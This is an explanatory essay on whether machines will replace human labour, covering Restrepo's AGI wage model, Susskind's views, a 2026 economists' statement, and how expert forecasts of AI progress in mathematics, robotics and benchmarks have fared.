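Because of comparative advantage, employers might not give machines every job that machines do better, even if neither laws nor preferences favoured people. Herbert Simon used this argument in 1960 to explain why computers would not put everyone out of work.

Suppose a person can check one set of accounts or hold one medical consultation in an hour. In the same time, a machine can check 20 sets of accounts or hold four consultations of the same quality. The machine is better at both, but each consultation takes it 15 minutes, in which it could have checked five sets of accounts. A person who holds a consultation gives up checking only one set. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense to use the machines for accounts and employ people for consultations.

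Comparative advantage gives the person work, but it does not guarantee a good wage. A clinic can replace an hour of the person's consultations with 15 minutes of machine time, so it will pay no more than that costs:

| Price of an hour of machine time | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|
| $100 | $25 |
| $20 | $5 |
| $4 | $1 |

In the first row, machine time is expensive because it is scarce. As companies build more machines, the price of machine time falls, and so does the most a clinic will pay a person. At $1 an hour, the person may decide the pay is too low to work at all, even though they still have a comparative advantage in consultations.

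How badly off the person would be depends on other prices. If machines make everything and every price falls as fast as the price of machine time, $5 buys what $25 used to. But rent may not fall, because machines cannot make more land in the places where people want to live.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that comparative advantage will keep people relevant as long as AI is expensive or can do only part of a job. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and so broadly capable that this argument no longer applies.

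### Restrepo's economy with AGI

Restrepo worked out what happens to wages if machines can do everything and computation keeps getting more plentiful. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computation used and *α* is the amount of computation needed to replace one unit of labour. If *α* is infinite, machines cannot do the work. Restrepo's AGI has arrived when *α* is finite for every kind of work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, the economists who discussed the chapter at a conference, commended him in their *Discussion* (2025) for defining AGI in economic terms.

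This definition concerns feasibility, as HLMI does, but it has no cost condition, so a job counts even if a machine would need an enormous amount of computation to do it. Restrepo includes physical work by assuming that computers can control suitable machinery, and he works out the consequences. Under this assumption, *Q* stands for energy as well as computation.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, is essential for growth. If the amount of it stays fixed while the rest of the economy grows, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

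The model predicts that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. It predicts this even though comparative advantage seems to imply that people and machines should specialise. If only people grew food, for example, the supply of computation would keep rising while the number of farmers did not. Food would become so expensive that it would pay to grow it with machines, even if they were relatively bad at it. Some supplementary work may stay with people because computation is more useful elsewhere.

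People's wages then depend on the computation they save. If *A* is the output that one more unit of computation produces, the wage approaches

*W* = *A* × *α*,

where *α* is for the task that is hardest to replace among those the worker can do. In the example of the clinic, that task is the consultation, and *α* is a quarter of an hour of machine time. In supplementary work that stays with people, the wage is lower than this. If it were higher, companies would automate the work.

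Wages therefore stop growing while the economy carries on. Labour's share of total income can be no larger than

human computation / (machine computation + human computation),

where human computation is the amount needed to replace everyone's work. As machine computation grows without limit, this share approaches zero.

Restrepo's figures show how far away that point may be. He puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. Matching eight billion brains would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 16 to 23 years, and labour's share could still be as high as half then. Brains are only a rough guide, since replacing a worker might take much more or much less computation than a brain performs. Restrepo also cites an estimate that capacity could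 eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Labour's share would then be less than a trillionth of a trillionth.

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. To prove this, he imagines a small, representative group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. If they could earn more there than in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. That is impossible if competitive markets already use labour as efficiently as possible.

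The proof covers total wages, so some workers may still lose a great deal. It also assumes that only skill and computation are scarce. If the zone needed land or energy, it would have to compete with the AGI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the proof would then fail.

The transition to this economy could be smooth or abrupt. If computation is scarce, companies automate gradually, workers move to other tasks and total wages rise. If computation is plentiful and companies lack only better software, a job can disappear as soon as the software works. When workers' last remaining task becomes automatable, their wage drops suddenly to the price of the computation that would replace them.

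Restrepo's result depends on the assumption that a machine can make up for lacking the human touch with a finite amount of extra computation. If people instead always spent 5% of their income on things they would accept only from a person, labour's share could never fall below 5%, and wages would grow along with the economy. Those wages still might not support everyone, because customers might spend the money on only a few people, such as famous singers.

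Restrepo's title refers to workers no longer being needed, a loss that higher pay would not make up for. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy they "would not be missed".

### Susskind and the economists who expect new tasks

Many economists doubt that people will run out of work, because technology has always created new kinds of work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models an economy in which machines take over old tasks while people move into new ones. In this model, labour's share of income can remain stable if new tasks appear fast enough.

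Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, accepts in *A World Without Work* (2020) that there is no fixed amount of work to be done. As technology makes people richer, they will want more and different things. But he disputes the assumption that people will be better than machines at supplying these things. Demand for horses, for example, did not keep growing with demand for transport after the car appeared.

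Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion in his 2025 chapter, although he helped develop the theory of new tasks. His definition of AGI covers every kind of productive work, so AGI could also do newly invented tasks, and people keep an advantage in those tasks only until it arrives.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how quickly machines can learn. A new task has no past examples to train on, but a person can often start doing it after a short explanation. As long as AI needs far more examples than people do, new tasks will go to people first, and people may do them for years before machines can. If AI learned from experience as quickly as people do, it could do new tasks from the start, and the record since 1940 would be a poor guide to the future.

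Susskind thinks the demand for human work will shrink over this century until there is too little for everyone who wants it, though he does not expect all work to disappear. He also thinks some people will be unable to take the jobs that remain, because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place or are unwilling to do that kind of work. In Restrepo's model, wages fall until everyone who wants a job has one, so this sort of unemployment does not occur.

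### The July 2026 statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel prize winners, published a statement on AI and the economy. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed it.

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reproduces the four-sentence statement in full. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They list "large-scale job displacement" among the risks and "major gains in living standards" among the opportunities. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI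 and to build institutions that steer it "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

The signatories qualify each forecast with "may" or "could", so their only firm claim is that people should prepare. They don't predict that machines will do all human work, and they give no probability or number of jobs. The ten-year timeframe applies to AI's power, not to its effect on employment.

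This wording allowed people with very different expectations to sign. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, said that AI may give societies only "a few years" to adapt. Acemoglu, who expects AI to displace 10% of jobs in a decade, signed, as did Cowen, who rejects the idea that everything will change in a year or two. Newsday reported that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also signed and called a drastic transformation of the economy "highly plausible". The technology leaders who signed include Eric Schmidt, Reid Hoffman, Yann LeCun and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*.

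The public argument that followed was about policy. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepted that AI "might have big effects" but objected to asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. But Acemoglu called steering AI "a first priority". He argued that good AI has to complement people. He thinks this requires a change of direction because he considers the pursuit of AGI "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

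## How the forecasts have fared and how much weight they deserve

Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, which was far too early. The dates that recent surveys gave for HLMI and FAOL are still in the future, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Unlike Simon, experts have mostly expected AI's mental abilities to advance more slowly than they did, while their forecasts about robots and employment have held up better so far.

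### Mathematics in three years instead of 27

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to prove theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals. The researchers gave a 50% chance that it would do so by 2045, and a 50% chance that it would solve long-unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, by 2050.

OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code long. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous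 ones. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this check far more stringent than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and confirmed that every step was valid.

By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI therefore reached both milestones about three years after the survey. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could manage it within a year, so by that definition AI reached them even sooner.

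A 50% date allows for early arrival, so this error is less absurd than it looks. If an exponential curve has its 50% date 27 years away, the chance of arrival within three years is

1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%.

The probability on the researchers' averaged curve was probably a little higher, because a few optimists can raise an average early on. Events with a 7% chance do happen, so one of them would prove little about the forecasters.

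But researchers did no better when AI Impacts asked again. Todd reports that in December 2024 their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### The small print of a Millennium Prize

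LEAP's panel considered the same prizes only a year before the solutions appeared. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The experts' figure for 2040 was 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

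These forecasts seem far too low, but they depended partly on the Clay Institute's procedures. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained the rules in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute. The problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

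A solution published at the end of 2026 therefore cannot count before the end of 2028. The institute has so far recognised one solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, and took seven years to do so. If it took that long again, it would recognise the new solution in 2033. So a panellist who gave 20% for 2030 could still score well, even though AI helped to solve two of the problems within fifteen months of the survey.

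Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, who had said early in 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was serious or a chief executive's exaggeration, and he gave it more weight than he thought the other panellists had. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve one first, but his timing was off by only a few months.

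### Laundry, wiring and driverless cars

The forecast dates for the physical milestones in the 2023 survey have not yet arrived. Researchers gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by 2033, and of wiring a new house by 2040.

Robots can already fold clothes, but folding them at a shop employee's speed is harder. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* says the internet is full of videos of humanoid robots folding shirts and doing backflips, but paid deployments are few enough to count on your fingers. Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. If he is right, the survey's date for laundry could also be several years too late.

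Wiring a house is a better test of whether robots can replace tradespeople. An electrician works in unfinished rooms that differ every time and pulls cable through spaces that are hard to see into, and a mistake can start a fire. Nobody seems to have shown a robot that can do the whole job, though the date forecast in the survey is still 14 years away.

Robots may become cheap before they can work as well as people. On Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. That price would help meet the cost condition in HLMI, but such a robot could still do the tasks much worse than a person.

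State of AI wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would tail off as companies struggled to find customers. Its *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reports that investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The doubts about customers may still prove correct, since investment shows only what investors hope for.

Driverless taxis will soon provide a test that involves actual jobs. They made about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. LEAP's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, while Mayland expected 2.2%. He thought the experts gave too little weight to manufacturing and to regulation that differs from city to city. If he is right, the experts will have overestimated how fast driverless taxis would spread, despite having underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

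### Forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026

As late as 2023, the forecasts seemed neither consistently too early nor consistently too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey with events and found it hard to conclude anything except that researchers had been "just right". Planned Obsolescence pointed out that progress in language models had nevertheless surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. These findings are compatible because only some of the 32 milestones involved language.

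More recent results are less flattering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament. For four measures of AI progress, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
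| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Participants underestimated software but overestimated industrial equipment, so they were evidently not pessimistic about technology in general.

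Another group, with much bolder expectations of AI, did well on benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had heard of the survey through a newsletter or posts on X from the AI Digest, which ran it. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts were

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
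| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts expected only half the revenue that the companies eventually earned. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch calculates that if they had tripled the correct figure, their forecast would still have been only $19.2 billion.

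Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were very slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference could be chance. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about how well those tests measure a machine's ability to do a job.

LEAP's experts expected AI to improve at programming much more slowly than it did. In late 2025, their median forecast for AI's score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That score is a crude measure because it came from solving five of 15 problems.

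The panel's forecasts for 2026 also became outdated quickly. In April and May, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters and the public, but they still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it predicted.

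Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result favours his own view, although he also lists his failures. Many of the forecasts he scored concern benchmarks or revenue, both of which have risen very fast. A comparison based on robots or employment would have been more favourable to the sceptics.

Company leaders look worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger. By September the site had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The difference comes mostly from scoring, because the site counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near success. The site also selects the most prominent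 predictions, which are unlikely to be typical.

One of the four misses was about a whole occupation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. His mistake is more like Simon's than like the recent errors about benchmarks.

### From benchmarks to jobs

If experts' forecasts for mathematics were too late, their other forecasts may be too late as well. The 2023 survey gives some support for this, because it put a 50% chance on AI solving a Millennium problem by 2050, three years later than its 50% date for HLMI, when machines would do every task better than people. Respondents who thought full automation was far away because they expected mathematical work to be among the last to be automated no longer have that reason.

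Forecasters may also have misjudged how progress works. Todd admits overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who expect scores to rise by the same number of points each year will underestimate progress in fields that follow this pattern, which might include robotics.

But shortening every forecast in proportion would be a mistake. Respondents expected the mathematics to take 27 years and it took three, so their forecast was nine times too long. Dividing the 93 years for FAOL by nine gives about ten years, which would bring full automation in 2034. The same correction cuts the 17 years for wiring a house to less than two, so robots should have been able to do it in 2025, but no one has shown that they could. The error about mathematics is therefore little guide to the error, if any, in forecasts of physical work.

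AI researchers have drawn broad conclusions from an impressive mental feat before. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field which says that its first generation believed understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but computers remained useless at most jobs. Mathematics resembles chess in that a computer can check the answer. However, a chess computer could do nothing else, whereas Claude also writes software and drafts letters, so the comparison is only a reason for caution.

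*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary office work, gives a better idea of how far AI is from substituting for all human labour. Experienced workers judged 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of task involving text. The researchers excluded purely physical tasks and those on which a language model seemed unlikely to save much time. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Success meant only that a manager would accept the work without edits. Across all models and tasks, 27% of the answers were better than an average worker's.

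The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, five halvings would reduce it from 30% to just under 1%, and they would take

5 × 2.2 = 11 years to 5 × 2.8 = 14 years,

or until about 2036 to 2039. Even then, nearly one answer in a hundred would still be unacceptable. Mertens and colleagues consider their projections fast because they assume that past progress continues, though the newest models in the study date from 2025 and later ones may be improving faster. On this evidence, machines could do nearly all text-based work well before 2047, but "every task" might take much longer.

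Experts have also been more accurate about employment than about benchmarks. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. The roboticist Brooks argues that technologies such as electricity and container shipping each took more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the economy. His examples concern adoption, so they give a reason to expect people to keep working for a long time, but not to think machines will be unable to do the work.

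### Reasons to discount the experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this raised the question of what "expert" meant. Tetlock went on to collect experts' forecasts, which were often no better than chance. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on several.

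AI researchers might reply that, unlike analysts of the Soviet Union, they build the thing they are forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, they did give higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the progress AI actually made. But across all 38 questions, neither the tournament's experts nor its superforecasters individually beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. A sensible forecast of AI's abilities therefore starts from the trend and departs from it only for a good reason. Forecasters of full automation have no such trend to start from, because nobody has measured year by year what share of all human work machines can do.

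People also tend to be too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% certain would contain AI's results in 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right. He found similar overconfidence on every question. A forecast of 1% or 99% from a single expert should usually count as something less extreme.

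Another objection is that people who expect AI to succeed are more likely to work on it, so agreement within the field partly reflects who joined. The early dates forecast at AGI conferences are some evidence of this. But such selection should make AI researchers too optimistic, and they were too pessimistic about mathematics and programming. Selection may still distort their views on nursing or building work, which they seldom see up close.

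Company leaders have a more obvious interest, because their companies are worth more if investors believe that AI will soon do most work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Academics have reputations to protect, which can make their forecasts more cautious. Muehlhauser quotes a historian's view that AI researchers learned to guard against exaggeration after the failures of the 1960s. Academics who predict something for 2100 also avoid the risk of being proved wrong within five years and looking foolish.

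When a speaker has a stake in a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it does not make the claim false. Readers who dismissed Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem because he runs an AI company would have made a worse forecast than Mayland. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight. For example, the developer of the strong care robot at the Beijing contest had reason to praise it but still called it a prototype.

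Thousands of agreeing experts may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. AI researchers read the same papers, try the same models and hear the same rumours, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent forecasters. The 2023 survey had 1,714 usable answers about HLMI. With a correlation of just 0.1, they would be worth about ten independent ones. Another thousand AI researchers would add almost nothing, while a few roboticists with different information might add a good deal.

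Sarma and colleagues find the move towards earlier dates more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But these methods are less independent than they look, because the people behind all of them saw ChatGPT arrive and many read one another's forecasts. Averaging forecasts removes individual mistakes but not shared ones. It is still worthwhile, since the tournament's median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical participant's.

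The most serious problem with long-range forecasts is the lack of feedback. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether they were right, but someone who gives 2116 as the date for full automation will never find out. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts whose outcomes are known among the field's main weaknesses.

Accuracy on short-range questions is not enough to identify good long-range forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy so far and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. Those views were about catastrophes, but the same probably holds for views about labour. More evidence will come in 2030, when the tournament's questions about labour force participation in rich countries can be scored.

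Using AI to make the forecasts would not remove this difficulty, because AI forecasters have no more feedback than people do on events many decades away. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how its accuracy declines on less ordinary ones.

### Weighing the claim part by part

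A forecast is hard to weigh without knowing what the forecasters were asked. Even Sarma and colleagues, who review the whole field, write that full automation of labour (FAOL) requires economic deployment, but AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore adoption.

The next step is to split the claim, because no group is expert on all of it. For the claim that by a certain year machines could do all human work for less than people cost, the parts are:

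- AI can do all cognitive work. AI researchers know most about this, and their recent errors suggest moving their dates earlier.
- Given that, robots can do all physical work. Roboticists know what the machines can do, while nurses and electricians know what the jobs involve.
- Given both, the machines cost less than people. This calls for engineers who build and run them, and economists who study energy, hardware and wages.

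Suppose that, for 2060, someone gives these parts probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The numbers are imaginary and serve only to show the method. The chance of the whole claim is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50.

Changing one number at a time shows which part matters most:

| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Cognitive work becomes certain | 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
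| Robotics looks much harder | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Robotics looks much easier | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Lower cost becomes an even bet | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.32 |

If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis convinced this forecaster that AI would certainly do all cognitive work by 2060, the total would rise by only six percentage points. News about robots could change the total by much more. The proof might also be a reason to expect faster progress in robotics, if AI that can do advanced mathematics can also design better robots. In that case, the forecaster should also raise the 0.7 and explain why.

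The word "given" matters because leaving it out could count the same doubt twice. Suppose robots could do all physical work only if AI could also do all cognitive work. The chance of both is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A roboticist asked only about robots might answer 0.63, having already allowed for the possibility that AI falls short. Multiplying that answer by 0.9 again would reduce the total from 0.50 to 0.45.

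Splitting the claim into too many conditions also tends to make it look unlikely. Two more conditions with a probability of 0.9 each would lower the combined probability to 0.41, and a sceptic could keep adding others. One safeguard is to estimate the probability of the whole claim directly as well. If the two estimates differ widely, at least one needs rechecking.

The result looks more exact than it is. Someone who could accept any figure from 0.4 to 0.9 for robotics should report a total between 0.29 and 0.65. The result also applies to a single year, so a full forecast needs the same calculation for several others. For each number, the forecaster has to allow for wars, bans on AI research and the last few tasks that prove unexpectedly hard to automate.

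The calculation also leaves out adoption, so predicting how many people would still be working in 2060 requires separate estimates, more from economists and lawyers than from AI researchers.
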